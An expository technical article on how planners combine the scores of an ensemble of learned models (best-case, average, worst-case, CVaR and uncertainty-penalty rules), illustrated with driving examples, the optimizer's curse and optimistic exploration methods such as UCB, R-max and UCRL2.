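# Optimism and pessimism in planners that use an ensemble of learned models

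## How a planner combines several learned models

A planner is the part of an automated system that chooses what the system does over the next few seconds or steps. In a self-driving car, it selects a path and a speed; in a robot arm, it selects a sequence of movements. Many planners now use a network trained on data to score how good each possible plan is. Some use several networks trained for this same task, which sometimes give the same plan very different scores. The planner has to choose one plan, so its designers must decide how to combine each plan's scores into one. They can use the highest score (optimism), the lowest (pessimism), or the average.

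### Proposing, scoring and choosing plans

A plan, in what follows, is a sequence of future positions or actions that the planner can choose to carry out. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDriveV2*, describe a driving planner that shows the basic procedure. Each plan is a list of points that the car should reach at fixed time intervals. The designers clustered recordings of human driving into 1,024 typical paths and 256 typical speed profiles, and any path can go with any profile, which gives about 262,000 plans. A network reads the camera images, scores paths and speed profiles separately, and discards the weak ones. It then scores the surviving combinations in full, and the car follows the plan with the highest score:

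$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; s(y, x)$$

Here $x$ is what the car observes, $y$ is a plan and $s$ is the score.

A fixed library of plans can nearly always include a good one, at least in familiar surroundings. *CoSel* (2026), which describes a planner built on the same design, reports that in the training data the closest plan in the library is typically 6 centimetres from the expert's actual route, and less than 23 centimetres from it in 99% of cases. The quality of the driving then depends on whether the network gives the good plan the top score.

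Other planners generate new candidates each time they plan. The method in *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) draws action sequences from a diffusion model (a network that turns random noise into plausible examples), then repeatedly refines them and keeps the best. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) adjust a plan in small steps, each chosen to raise its score. In every case, a learned model has to score the candidates, and the meaning of the score depends on what that model learned.

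Some models learn **expert behaviour**. Filos and colleagues train a network on recordings of an expert driver to estimate how likely the expert would be to follow plan $y$ in scene $x$. The planner looks for a plan that the expert would be likely to follow and that ends near the destination. Designers do not have to define good driving. However, the model does not score collisions separately, so a plan that hits a wall gets a low score only because experts do not drive into walls.

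A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The planner feeds each prediction back into the model and adds up the reward along the predicted path. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) did this for simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their planner searches for the action sequence with the highest expected reward, carries out only the first action, and plans again from the robot's new state.

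Models of **reward** estimate how desirable an outcome is, and they are usually learned because nobody can write a formula for it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studies language models, where a complete answer to a question takes the place of a plan. In one of the paper's set-ups, the language model writes up to 12,500 answers to the same question, a reward model scores each answer, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

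These models make different kinds of errors. A dynamics model can predict that a car will grip the road when it would actually skid, while a reward model can give a high score to an outcome that people would dislike. A system may also contain more than one kind of model. The planner in *Generative Trajectory Planning* learns both dynamics and reward, but trains several copies of only the dynamics model. To combine scores, a planner only needs each model to produce a number for each plan.

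### Uncertainty in a town without roundabouts

Suppose a car learns to drive from recordings made in a town with crossroads but no roundabouts. At one crossroads, half the recorded drivers turn left and half turn right. More recordings would let the car estimate this proportion more precisely, but not predict which way the next driver will turn. This is aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice), which comes from randomness in the world that more data does not remove.

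Now the car leaves town and meets a roundabout. The roundabout is out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations in the training data. One network may have learned that a driver continues straight over a junction to the road on the far side. Another may have learned that a driver keeps to the kerb. Both rules could fit the recordings from the town about equally well, but they lead to different places at a roundabout. Uncertainty about which model is right is called epistemic uncertainty.

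The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends partly on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as what more data cannot reduce *given the model class*, because a richer model may capture structure that a simpler one treats as noise. For example, a network that receives turn indicators as input will predict the drivers at the crossroads with much less uncertainty. Researchers also use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" loosely. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), the machine-learning literature uses each term for several different mathematical quantities.

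Epistemic uncertainty is commonly defined as the kind that more data would reduce, but this definition doesn't specify which data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example in which a hidden coin flip determines what happens at place 1 and has no influence on place 0, where all the training data come from. However much of this data the learner collects, its uncertainty about place 1 stays at exactly one bit, and a single observation at place 1 removes it. Likewise, another million kilometres in the same town would leave the models as uncertain about the roundabout as before, while a few recordings from the next town might resolve that uncertainty. Young also shows that if one observation in ten thousand comes from place 1, the learner needs on the order of ten thousand observations before its uncertainty about place 1 falls much.

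Bayesian statistics describes this state of knowledge by assigning a probability to each possible model and revising those probabilities in light of the data. The revised probabilities are called the posterior. In the example, both "straight over" and "keep to the kerb" would retain a good deal of posterior probability, because the recordings barely distinguish them.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large neural network, so practitioners instead train an ensemble of models for the same task, which differ because of randomness in training. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Chua and colleagues trained each network on its own random resample of the data, and found five networks sufficient for all their experiments. The planner then treats the members as if they were a few equally weighted draws from the posterior.

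Ideally, the members agree where they had training data and disagree where they had none. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* explains that different networks may settle into different answers far from the data because training generally doesn't constrain their outputs there. A single network can predict how much an outcome will vary, but Chua and colleagues point out that this predicted spread takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data, so it doesn't reliably show where the network lacks data. An ensemble is still only a rough approximation of the posterior, and its members can easily make the same mistake when they share an architecture and training data.

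### The rules for combining scores

$J_k(y)$ is the score that model $k$ gives to plan $y$, and $K$ is the number of models in the ensemble. With a dynamics model, this score is already an expectation over the randomness the model predicts, so the rules below deal only with differences between models.

The **best-case rule** chooses the plan whose highest score from any model is greatest:

$$\arg\max_y \; \max_k \; J_k(y)$$

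The **average rule** chooses the plan with the highest mean score, where $w_k$ is the posterior probability of model $k$ (in an ensemble, usually just $1/K$):

$$\arg\max_y \; \sum_k w_k \, J_k(y)$$

The **worst-case rule** chooses the plan whose lowest score from any model is greatest:

$$\arg\max_y \; \min_k \; J_k(y)$$

Under all three rules, the planner reduces each plan's scores to one number before comparing plans. The order makes no difference for the best-case rule, because the planner could instead find the top-scoring plan under each model and choose the one with the highest score. The other two rules can select a plan that isn't ranked first under any model, because it scores acceptably under all of them.

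Chua and colleagues apply the average rule by simulating many copies of the robot, assigning each copy to one of the networks, and averaging the reward over the copies. In one version, each copy keeps the same network for the whole route, which reflects the idea that the same dynamics hold throughout. In another, each copy switches networks at random from step to step.

The simplest option between optimism and pessimism is to **sample a single model** at random from the posterior and do whatever it ranks highest. A planner with only one network effectively does this, since a different random seed would have produced a different network.

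A second option is **conditional value at risk** (CVaR), which comes from finance and is the mean of the worst fraction of the scores. Let $J_{(1)}(y) \le J_{(2)}(y) \le \dots \le J_{(K)}(y)$ be the scores of plan $y$ in rising order. Taking the worst $m$ of the $K$ models gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{m/K}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} J_{(j)}(y)$$

With $m = 1$ this is the worst-case score, and with $m = K$ it is the plain average. Filos and colleagues suggest CVaR for cases where the posterior gives some probability to every conceivable model. One of those models may be absurd and give good plans very low scores, which would then determine the strict minimum. An ensemble of five is less exposed to this problem, though one badly trained member could have the same effect.

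The remaining option is to subtract an **uncertainty penalty**, an amount in proportion to the models' disagreement about the plan. With $\bar J(y)$ for the mean score and $\sigma(y)$ for the standard deviation across models, the planner maximises

$$\bar J(y) - \beta\,\sigma(y)$$

The designer sets $\beta$, and $\beta = 0$ gives the average rule. Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance, $\sigma^2$, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily relative to small ones than subtracting a multiple of $\sigma$ does. A coefficient tuned for one penalty will not suit the other.

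A system can use different rules for different purposes. The planner in *Generative Trajectory Planning* takes the maximum over its dynamics models when it acts, and the median when it calculates the values it learns from.

These rules are older than machine learning. They come from decision theory, which studies how to choose an act when its consequences depend on an unknown state of nature. Here the unknown state is which model is right. The worst-case rule is Abraham Wald's maximin, which he adapted from John von Neumann's theory of games by treating nature as an opponent. The average rule corresponds to maximising expected utility under one's own beliefs, the approach of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage. In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the best-case and worst-case rules, and *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) gives its formula as $\alpha$ times the best outcome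 plus $(1-\alpha)$ times the worst. Setting $\alpha = 1$ produces the best-case rule, and setting $\alpha = 0$ produces the worst-case rule.

When the scores come from a model of expert behaviour, they measure how expert-like a plan is, not how bad a crash would be. Their average is therefore an expected utility only if one treats resemblance to an expert as the utility.

### A worked example

Suppose the car at the roundabout has three models of expert behaviour and three candidate plans. Plan A is to drive straight across the central island, and plan B is to enter against the traffic. Both end in a crash. Plan C is to slow down and follow the circle, which is safe. The scores are log-likelihoods, so numbers closer to zero are better, and a difference of 1 means one plan is about 2.7 times as likely as another. The numbers are invented, but the example is based on one that Filos and colleagues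 use to introduce their driving method.

| Plan | Result | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Highest | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | crash | −1 | −10 | −8 | **−1** | −6.33 | −10 |
| B | crash | −9 | −2 | −7 | −2 | −6.00 | −9 |
| C | safe | −3 | −3 | −4 | −3 | **−3.33** | **−4** |

The best-case rule picks A, because model 1 gives it −1 and no other score in the table is as high. That model 2 gives the same plan −10 has no effect on the result. The average rule and the worst-case rule both pick C. (Averaging the likelihoods themselves, before taking logarithms, is a different rule and can favour a different plan.)

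Sampling a single model leads to a crash two times out of three, since only model 3 ranks C first. CVaR over the worst two thirds averages the two lowest scores, which gives −9 for A, −8 for B and −3.5 for C, so it picks C. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average as an uncertainty penalty also picks C, with scores of −10.19 for A, −8.94 for B and −3.80 for C. Such a penalty often serves as a softer substitute for the worst-case rule, but here it is harsher on A, whose penalised score is below all three models' scores. Hurwicz's compromise picks C until the weight on the best outcome passes three quarters, then picks A.

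The safety of the average rule depends on its weights. If the data had given model 1 a posterior probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1, A would average −2.6 and C −3.1, so the planner would choose A and the car would drive into the island. The worst-case rule would still pick C, because it ignores how probable each model is.

The scale of the scores matters too. If 10 is added to every score from model 2, that model still ranks the plans as before. The average rule still picks C, because every plan's mean rises by the same amount, but the best-case rule switches from A to B. Likelihoods can't be shifted this way, because a model's probabilities over all possible plans must add up to one. Many reward models can, because they learn only from comparisons between pairs of answers, which determine the differences between scores but not their general level. A planner that takes a maximum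 or minimum over such models should first put their scores on a common scale.

Averaging and pessimism choose the same plan in this table, but they can disagree. If one plan scored −1, −1 and −9 under the three models and another scored −5 under all of them, the average rule would pick the first plan (−3.67 against −5) and the worst-case rule would pick the second (−5 against −9). Both rules would fail if C were the plan that crashed and all three models had missed the danger for the same reason, because both would still choose C.

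### Two meanings of "confident"

People who write about ensembles use "confident" in two easily confused senses. Sometimes it describes a single model that gives one option a very high score. Google PAIR uses it this way for a network trained on handwritten digits that classifies a picture of a shoe as a "2" with complete certainty. Model 1 is confident about plan A in the same sense.

At other times "confident" describes the whole ensemble and means that all its members agree about a plan. Filos and colleagues measure disagreement by the variance of a plan's scores across the models. In the table the variance is 14.9 for plan A, 8.7 for plan B and 0.2 for plan C. The models disagree most about plan A, which is also the plan with the highest confidence from any single model.

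A plan can be bad even when the models agree on its score. If every model gave a fourth plan a score of −12, the scores would have no variance, but every rule above would still rank the plan last. This is why the planner subtracts the uncertainty penalty from the average score instead of ranking plans by the penalty alone. But the two meanings can lead to opposite actions. A planner that follows its most confident model takes plan A into the island, while one that requires a good score from all three models takes plan C around it.

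## Why the most confident model can mislead

In the roundabout example, model 1's high score for crossing the central island may reflect something it learned about junctions that the other two models did not. But in an unfamiliar scene, a model can also give a plan a very high score for reasons unrelated to the plan's quality.

### Confidence far from the training data

Far from the training data, a network's outputs depend on its design and on chance details of its training. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied this behaviour in classifiers built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. An input that moves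 outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, the gap between the top class's score and the others normally grows in proportion to the distance.

The network turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the gaps between them. With two classes and a gap of 2, the top class gets a probability of 88%. When the input is five times further out, the gap is about 10 and the probability is 99.995%. Hein and colleagues proved that the probability approaches 100% as the input moves further out in almost every direction, even though the input becomes less like anything in the training data.

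They also multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until a network was 99.9% confident about them. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Most of the resulting images had pixel values above the permitted range, and the theorem does not cover inputs restricted to that range. The CIFAR-10 network has ten classes, so an uninformed guess would warrant 10% confidence. On images within the permitted range, its average confidence was 94.9% for new photographs of the kinds it was trained on, 80.0% for photographs of house numbers and 82.5% for noise.

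Despite these averages, the network's confidence still carries some information. In 85% of cases, the network is more confident about a randomly chosen familiar photograph than about a randomly chosen house number. However, nobody selected these images for their confidence. When Hein and colleagues adjusted noise images in small steps to raise the network's confidence, its average confidence in them reached 100%, and it was more confident about a familiar photograph than about the adjusted noise in fewer than 4% of cases. A planner that refines its candidates to raise their scores is doing a similar search.

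Training can reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise, including noise adjusted in this way. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy. Its confidence stayed at 76% on photographs of unfamiliar objects from a related dataset, so the training helped much less with images that resembled the familiar ones.

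Even a model that estimates how likely an input is can rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, using a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, where a lower number means a likelier image, while images of house numbers, which the model had never seen, averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, or a likelihood ratio of about 2³³⁰⁰ in favour of the house numbers.

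Their explanation is that images of house numbers have about the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less, which places them near the centre of the learned distribution, where the density is high. Images of a single flat colour scored better still, at 0.589. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also describes this tendency of models to assign higher likelihoods to "simpler" data. Nalisnick and colleagues also averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained models, but the gap hardly changed because all five had the same tendency. This shows that the models in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong about unfamiliar data, though the result does not transfer directly to the driving models of Filos and colleagues, which rate plans for a given scene rather than whole images.

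*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) finds problems even with models that pass the usual tests. It studies models that predict the results of decisions, such as which city to settle a refugee in. Designers normally regularise such models, pulling their estimates towards simple values so that they do not fit noise. This leaves a bias that can be small and stable on the historical data but become large when someone uses the model to choose different decisions. High accuracy on test data therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on the plans a planner will pick.

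### The optimizer's curse

Suppose each model's errors are pure noise, so that it overrates any given plan as often and by as much as it underrates it. The plan with the highest score will still tend to be overrated, because an error that raises a plan's score makes it more likely to rank first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of plan $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its score. Let $c$ be the plan with the highest score and $b$ the plan that is truly best. Then

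$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_c - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The first step holds because no plan is truly better than $b$, and the second because no plan scores higher than $c$. The right-hand side is the error on one fixed plan, and this error averages zero. The left-hand side is the amount by which the planner overrates its chosen plan, so that amount must average at least zero. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) reaches the same conclusion from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages.

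The effect grows with the number of plans. If $n$ plans are equally good and their errors are independent, the probability that every error is below $v$ is $F(v)^n$, where $F(v)$ is the probability that a single error is below $v$. This is the distribution of the largest error, and its mean is the expected overrating. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation $s$, Smith and Winkler give an expected overrating of $0.56s$ for two plans, $0.85s$ for three and $1.54s$ for ten.

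In this example, an ensemble of five models scores 64 equally good plans, and each of the 320 scores has an independent error with standard deviation $s$. With one model, the planner takes the highest of 64 errors. Under the best-case rule, it takes the highest of all 320. Under the average rule, it takes the highest of 64 averages, each with a standard deviation of only $s/\sqrt5$. Under the worst-case rule, it takes the highest of 64 minimums, each of which exceeds $v$ only if all five errors for that plan do. The table gives the distribution of the selected error under each rule, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $v$ is in units of $s$. The next column gives the mean, found by numerical integration. The last two columns show the effect of correlation between the models' errors on the same plan when errors on different plans remain independent.

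| Rule | Probability that the winning error is below $v$ | Overrating, independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | $\Phi(v)^{64}$ | $2.3s$ | $2.3s$ | $2.3s$ |
| Best-case | $\Phi(v)^{320}$ | $2.9s$ | $2.9s$ | $2.3s$ |
| Average | $\Phi(\sqrt5\,v)^{64}$ | $1.0s$ | $1.8s$ | $2.3s$ |
| Worst-case | $[1-(1-\Phi(v))^5]^{64}$ | $0.3s$ | $1.1s$ | $2.3s$ |

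The small number for the worst-case rule is partly a coincidence. The lowest of five errors averages $-1.16s$, so the rule underrates each plan on average, but choosing the best of 64 plans raises the average error by about $1.4s$. The two effects cancel almost exactly with 20 plans, and with fewer the planner underrates the plan it chooses.

Overrating does no harm in this example, because any of the 64 plans would have been equally good. It does harm when it changes the choice for the worse. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. Choosing by score finds the best option 73% of the time, and the overrating averages 0.54 standard deviations. (Their original paper had 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding an error in their simulation.)

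The danger is greater when the models make larger errors about unfamiliar plans than about familiar ones. Suppose a planner has one familiar plan, which every model correctly scores at 1, and ten unfamiliar plans, which are worth 0 but receive scores with independent errors of standard deviation 1. With a single model, the planner picks an unfamiliar plan 82% of the time, because at least one of the ten will probably score above 1. With five models, it picks an unfamiliar plan more than 99.9% of the time under the best-case rule, 12% under the average rule, and 0.1% under the worst-case rule.

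Caution inevitably looks good in this example because the unfamiliar plans are worse than the familiar one. If the only alternative to the familiar plan were an unfamiliar one worth 1.5, the average rule would choose it 87% of the time and the worst-case rule only 16%.

These advantages of combining models depend heavily on the independence of their errors. If errors on the same plan have correlation $\rho$, an average over $K$ models has standard deviation

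$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}}$$

For five models and a correlation of 0.5 this is $0.77s$, against $0.45s$ for independent errors. Adding models lowers the figure, but never below $s\sqrt\rho$. If the models make identical errors, all the rules are equivalent to using one model. How close a real ensemble comes to that case has to be measured by experiment.

By contrast, correlation between the errors on different plans reduces the bias. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options, each of which an analyst overrates or underrates by a fixed amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one option looks too good 75% of the time. If the two errors are always the same, this happens only 50% of the time and the bias disappears. Candidate driving plans often share their first few metres, so 64 of them may offer far fewer than 64 separate chances for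 an error to make a plan look too good. Correlation reduces the bias of the best-case rule less than that of the other rules. If each of the five models had its own error, the same on every plan, the average rule would have no bias, but the best-case rule would use the model with the highest scores and overrate its plan by $1.16s$.

Smith and Winkler propose treating each plan's score as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior estimate of what plans are usually worth. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, this halves each score's distance from the prior mean. Noisier scores move further toward the mean, so an unfamiliar plan, whose score is noisier, needs a higher score to be chosen. The correction removes the expected disappointment if the probabilities it uses are right, but Ben-Haim asks where a decision-maker would get them.

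A simpler check is to choose the plan with one model and evaluate it with another, trained on separate data. This works if the models' errors are independent noise, because the second model's errors won't systematically favor the chosen plan. Bastani and colleagues show that it fails when both models share a bias. In their simulation of refugee placement, no assignment could improve on a random one, yet a published method for choosing and evaluating assignments predicted an improvement in employment of around 60%. Published studies of real placements had used this kind of evaluation to report gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation does not prove that those gains were false, and one of the research groups has since produced new estimates that don't depend on a predictive model.

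A designer also cannot avoid the curse by keeping only the ensemble member with the best test results. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) analyses the same upward bias in the measured performance of the model that scores best in a comparison on shared validation data.

### Likelihoods from different models

A model of expert driving creates a further problem, because its score depends on how much variation it expects. Tigas, Filos and colleagues, in *Robust Imitative Planning*, a 2019 workshop paper, describe a network that predicts a centre $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for the car's next position and repeats this step by step. For one coordinate $y$ with a normal distribution, the score is the log-density

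$$\log q(y) = -\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log\sigma - \tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

At the centre the first term is zero, so halving $\sigma$ raises the score by $\log 2$, or 0.69. A plan of eight points in two dimensions has 16 coordinates, so halving $\sigma$ for all of them raises the highest possible score by 11.1. In the roundabout table, a difference of 2 was enough to send the car into the island. The best-case rule therefore tends to pick the plan scored highest by whichever model predicts the narrowest range, even if that model is no more accurate than the others about where an expert would go.

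The narrow model's high peak comes with lower densities further out. The best-case rule uses only the peak, which can be arbitrarily high because a density, unlike a probability, has no upper limit.

On familiar data, training discourages a model from predicting too narrow a spread. If the predicted spread is half the true one, the model gains 0.69 per coordinate from the higher peak but loses 1.5 on average because real drivers often fall outside its range. The net loss is 0.81 per coordinate, or 12.9 for the whole plan, so training widens the spread. Training has made no such correction for a roundabout that never appeared in the data. Tigas and colleagues warn that following the most confident model there "can prove catastrophic", because its confidence may be unjustified.

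The other rules reduce this effect without removing it. Suppose two models predict positions 4 metres apart along one coordinate, with spreads of 0.5 metres and 1 metre. The best-case rule chooses the narrow model's position. The average rule weights each position by $1/\sigma^2$, so the narrow model counts four times as much and the rule chooses a point 0.8 metres from its position. The worst-case rule chooses the point where the two densities are equal, about 1.4 metres away. A neutral compromise would be the midpoint, 2 metres away. Giving every model the same fixed spread would remove the narrow model's advantage, but the models could no longer represent how much drivers vary.

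### Treating luck as a choice

A planner can also be overoptimistic with a single model that is exactly right. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes this in planners that learn one model of both the car's actions and what happened around it in recorded drives. The model predicts the next item in a recording much as a language model predicts the next word. One such planner, Trajectory Transformer, searches for a predicted sequence with a high total reward. Another, Decision Transformer, takes a target reward as input and produces the actions that accompanied such rewards in the data.

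Villaflor and colleagues illustrate the problem with two actions. The first gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the second gives 6 or 4. The averages are 0 and 5, so the second action is better. But a search for the best complete sequence finds the first action followed by the reward of 10. It has maximised over the outcome $o$ as well as the action $a$, although the planner controls only the action:

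$$\max_a \max_o R(a,o) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \max_a \mathbb{E}_o\big[R(a,o)\big]$$

This is optimism about aleatoric uncertainty. More data would not remove it, because the model already predicts both outcomes correctly. An ensemble would not remove it either if each member made the same kind of search. The best-case rule, by contrast, is optimistic about which model is right.

Villaflor and colleagues separate the two by training one model to generate possible behaviours for the car and another to generate possible responses from the world. Their planner tries every behaviour with every response, up to 256 combinations, and chooses the behaviour whose worst predicted result is best. They tested it first on a toy task in which a car follows another that brakes hard without warning half the time, and then on two benchmarks in the driving simulator CARLA.

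| Planner | Toy task, runs without a crash | NoCrash benchmark, successful runs | Leaderboard benchmark, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, worst predicted response | 100% | 96.3% | 68.5 |
| Decision Transformer, highest target in the data | 50% | 92.0% | 63.4 |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 100% | 96.0% | 70.4 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 100% | 89.0% | 55.7 |
| Imitation of the recorded driving | 100% | 95.3% | 51.7 |
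| Implicit Q-Learning | not tested | 99.0% | 66.5 |

The toy task shows the mechanism most clearly. With the highest target return, Decision Transformer crashed every time the car in front braked, as if its own actions could keep the road clear. Trajectory Transformer avoided crashes with its default settings but drove slowly, and a more aggressive search lowered its success rate to 91.7%. The planner with separate models never crashed and earned an average reward of 78.5, almost matching the best controller used to collect the data.

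The benchmark results are less clear. Several of the gaps between methods are smaller than the variation between each method's three training runs. A hand-tuned Decision Transformer did slightly better on Leaderboard, although Villaflor and colleagues found it hard to guess the right target return without testing it in the simulator. Implicit Q-Learning did best on NoCrash. It uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns how to act from a fixed dataset without trying actions, and it estimates the value of actions cautiously instead of searching through predicted futures. The two-action example doesn't favour pessimism over averaging either, because both would choose the second action once the planner stops treating the outcome as something it can choose.

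## The case for optimism

The optimizer's curse means a planner usually overrates the plan it chooses. Supporters of optimism reply that a planner that learns from its own results should overrate unfamiliar plans on purpose. The planner collects the reward if the model that favoured the plan is right; otherwise, the result corrects the model and the planner chooses better next time.

Suppose a delivery robot makes 5 deliveries a day by the main road and has never taken the canal path. It has two equally probable models. One predicts 8 deliveries a day by the path, and the other predicts none because a locked gate would hold the robot up until evening. The average rule gives the path a score of 4, so the robot takes the road every day. Driving on the road produces no data about the path, so the scores never change.

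The best-case rule tries the path on the first day. If the gate is open, the robot makes 8 deliveries that day and every day after. If the gate is locked, the robot loses 5 deliveries and goes back to the road for good. Over 100 days the best-case rule makes 647.5 deliveries on average, against 500 for the average rule. (A planner that averaged over whole 100-day strategies would also try the path, so the example only counts against averaging one day at a time.)

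A planner that always follows its best-fitting model can settle on a model that correctly predicts the results of the planner's own actions but is wrong about actions the planner never takes. Control theorists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) call it the closed-loop identification problem in *Optimistic World Models*. As a remedy, Kumar and Becker proposed in 1982 choosing the model partly for its fit to the data and partly for the reward it predicts, with less and less weight on the reward as data accumulate.

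### Upper confidence bounds

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest version of the problem. A gambler repeatedly pulls one of several slot-machine arms, each with an unknown average payout, and sees only the payout of that arm. An arm's upper confidence bound is the highest average payout it could plausibly have, given its results so far. The gambler always pulls the arm with the highest bound. Mete and colleagues credit this method to Lai and Robbins (1985). For payouts between 0 and 1, a common version by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) uses

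$$U_k = \hat\mu_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_k}}$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is the average payout of arm $k$ so far, $n_k$ is the number of times the gambler has pulled it, and $t$ is the total number of pulls.

If arm A has averaged 0.6 over 90 pulls and arm B has averaged 0.5 over 10, A's bound is 0.92 and B's is 1.46, so the gambler pulls B. If B keeps averaging 0.5, its bound drops below A's after 44 more pulls and the gambler returns to A. The gambler still tries B occasionally, because $\ln t$ slowly raises the bound of any arm that isn't being pulled. Over $T$ pulls, the total loss from an arm that is worse than the best one by $g$ grows only in proportion to $(\log T)/g$.

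### The optimistic inequality

The same reasoning applies to plans. Let $V(y)$ be the true value of plan $y$ and $U(y)$ its optimistic value, meaning its highest score under any model that the data leave plausible. If the true model is among the plausible ones, $U(y)$ is never below $V(y)$. Let $y^*$ be the truly best plan and $\hat y$ the plan with the highest optimistic value, which the planner carries out. Then

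$$V(y^*) \;\le\; U(y^*) \;\le\; U(\hat y)$$

and subtracting $V(\hat y)$ from both ends gives

$$V(y^*) - V(\hat y) \;\le\; U(\hat y) - V(\hat y)$$

The left-hand side is the loss against the best plan, and the right-hand side is the overestimate on the plan the planner carried out. For example, when the robot finds the gate locked, its loss is 5 and its overestimate is 8.

Errors about all the other plans have dropped out, and carrying out $\hat y$ produces evidence about the one error that remains. (Pessimism has a mirror-image inequality, in which the underestimate on the best plan limits the loss.)

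Repeating a plan shrinks its overestimate. Suppose that $n$ trials reveal a plan's value to within $c/\sqrt n$ in either direction, the usual rate for an average of noisy results. The optimistic value is then at most $2c/\sqrt n$ too high. Over $n$ trials these overestimates add up to at most $4c\sqrt n$. With $K$ plans and $T$ trials in all, the sum is largest when every plan gets an equal share of the trials, so

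$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(y^*) - V(\hat y_t)\big] \;\le\; 4c\sqrt{KT}$$

apart from the losses on the first trial of each plan. The average loss per trial is at most $4c\sqrt{K/T}$, so four times as many trials halve this limit.

### R-max and UCRL2

In most planning problems, an action also changes the state of the world, and the planner may have to pass through several familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one. A survey of 1996 had listed optimism under "Ad-Hoc Techniques" for such problems. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, gave it a formal justification. Their algorithm also handles games against an opponent. Without an opponent, and with a finite number of states and actions, it works as follows:

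1. The planner marks every action in every state as unknown. In its model, an unknown action leads to an imaginary state that pays the maximum possible reward, $R_{max}$, at every step from then on.
2. The planner computes the best plan for the next $T$ steps in this model and starts to carry it out.
3. After each action, it records the reward and the next state.
4. Once it has tried an action in some state a set number of times, it marks that action as known there and replaces the imaginary outcome with the recorded ones.
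5. It computes a new plan and continues from step 2.

The planner always follows the best plan in its model, and the imaginary rewards draw it towards unknown actions, so it needs no separate rule for when to explore. If a plan is unlikely to reach an unknown action, the model is accurate about nearly everything that will happen, so the plan's true value is close to its optimistic value, which is at least as high as the best achievable. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, for any margin $\alpha$, either the plan's average reward is within $\alpha$ of the best achievable, or the planner has a probability of at least $\alpha/R_{max}$ of trying an unknown action. The number of unknown actions is finite, so the exploration eventually ends.

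The proof limits the number of steps to a polynomial in the size of the problem, but that number can be very large. For 10 states, plans of 10 steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an error tolerance of 0.1, the formula in the proof requires 64 billion trials of each action in each state. A usable version has to require far fewer trials, and the proof does not cover that case.

R-max treats an action as completely unknown until it reaches the threshold, and as known from then on. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents UCRL2, which instead puts a range around each estimated reward and transition probability and narrows it with every trial. Every model within these ranges counts as plausible, and the planner picks the one that allows the highest average reward, together with the best policy for it (a policy is a rule that gives an action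 for each state). It follows this policy until it has doubled the number of trials of some action in some state, and then recalculates.

For $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the total loss over $T$ steps is at most

$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}$$

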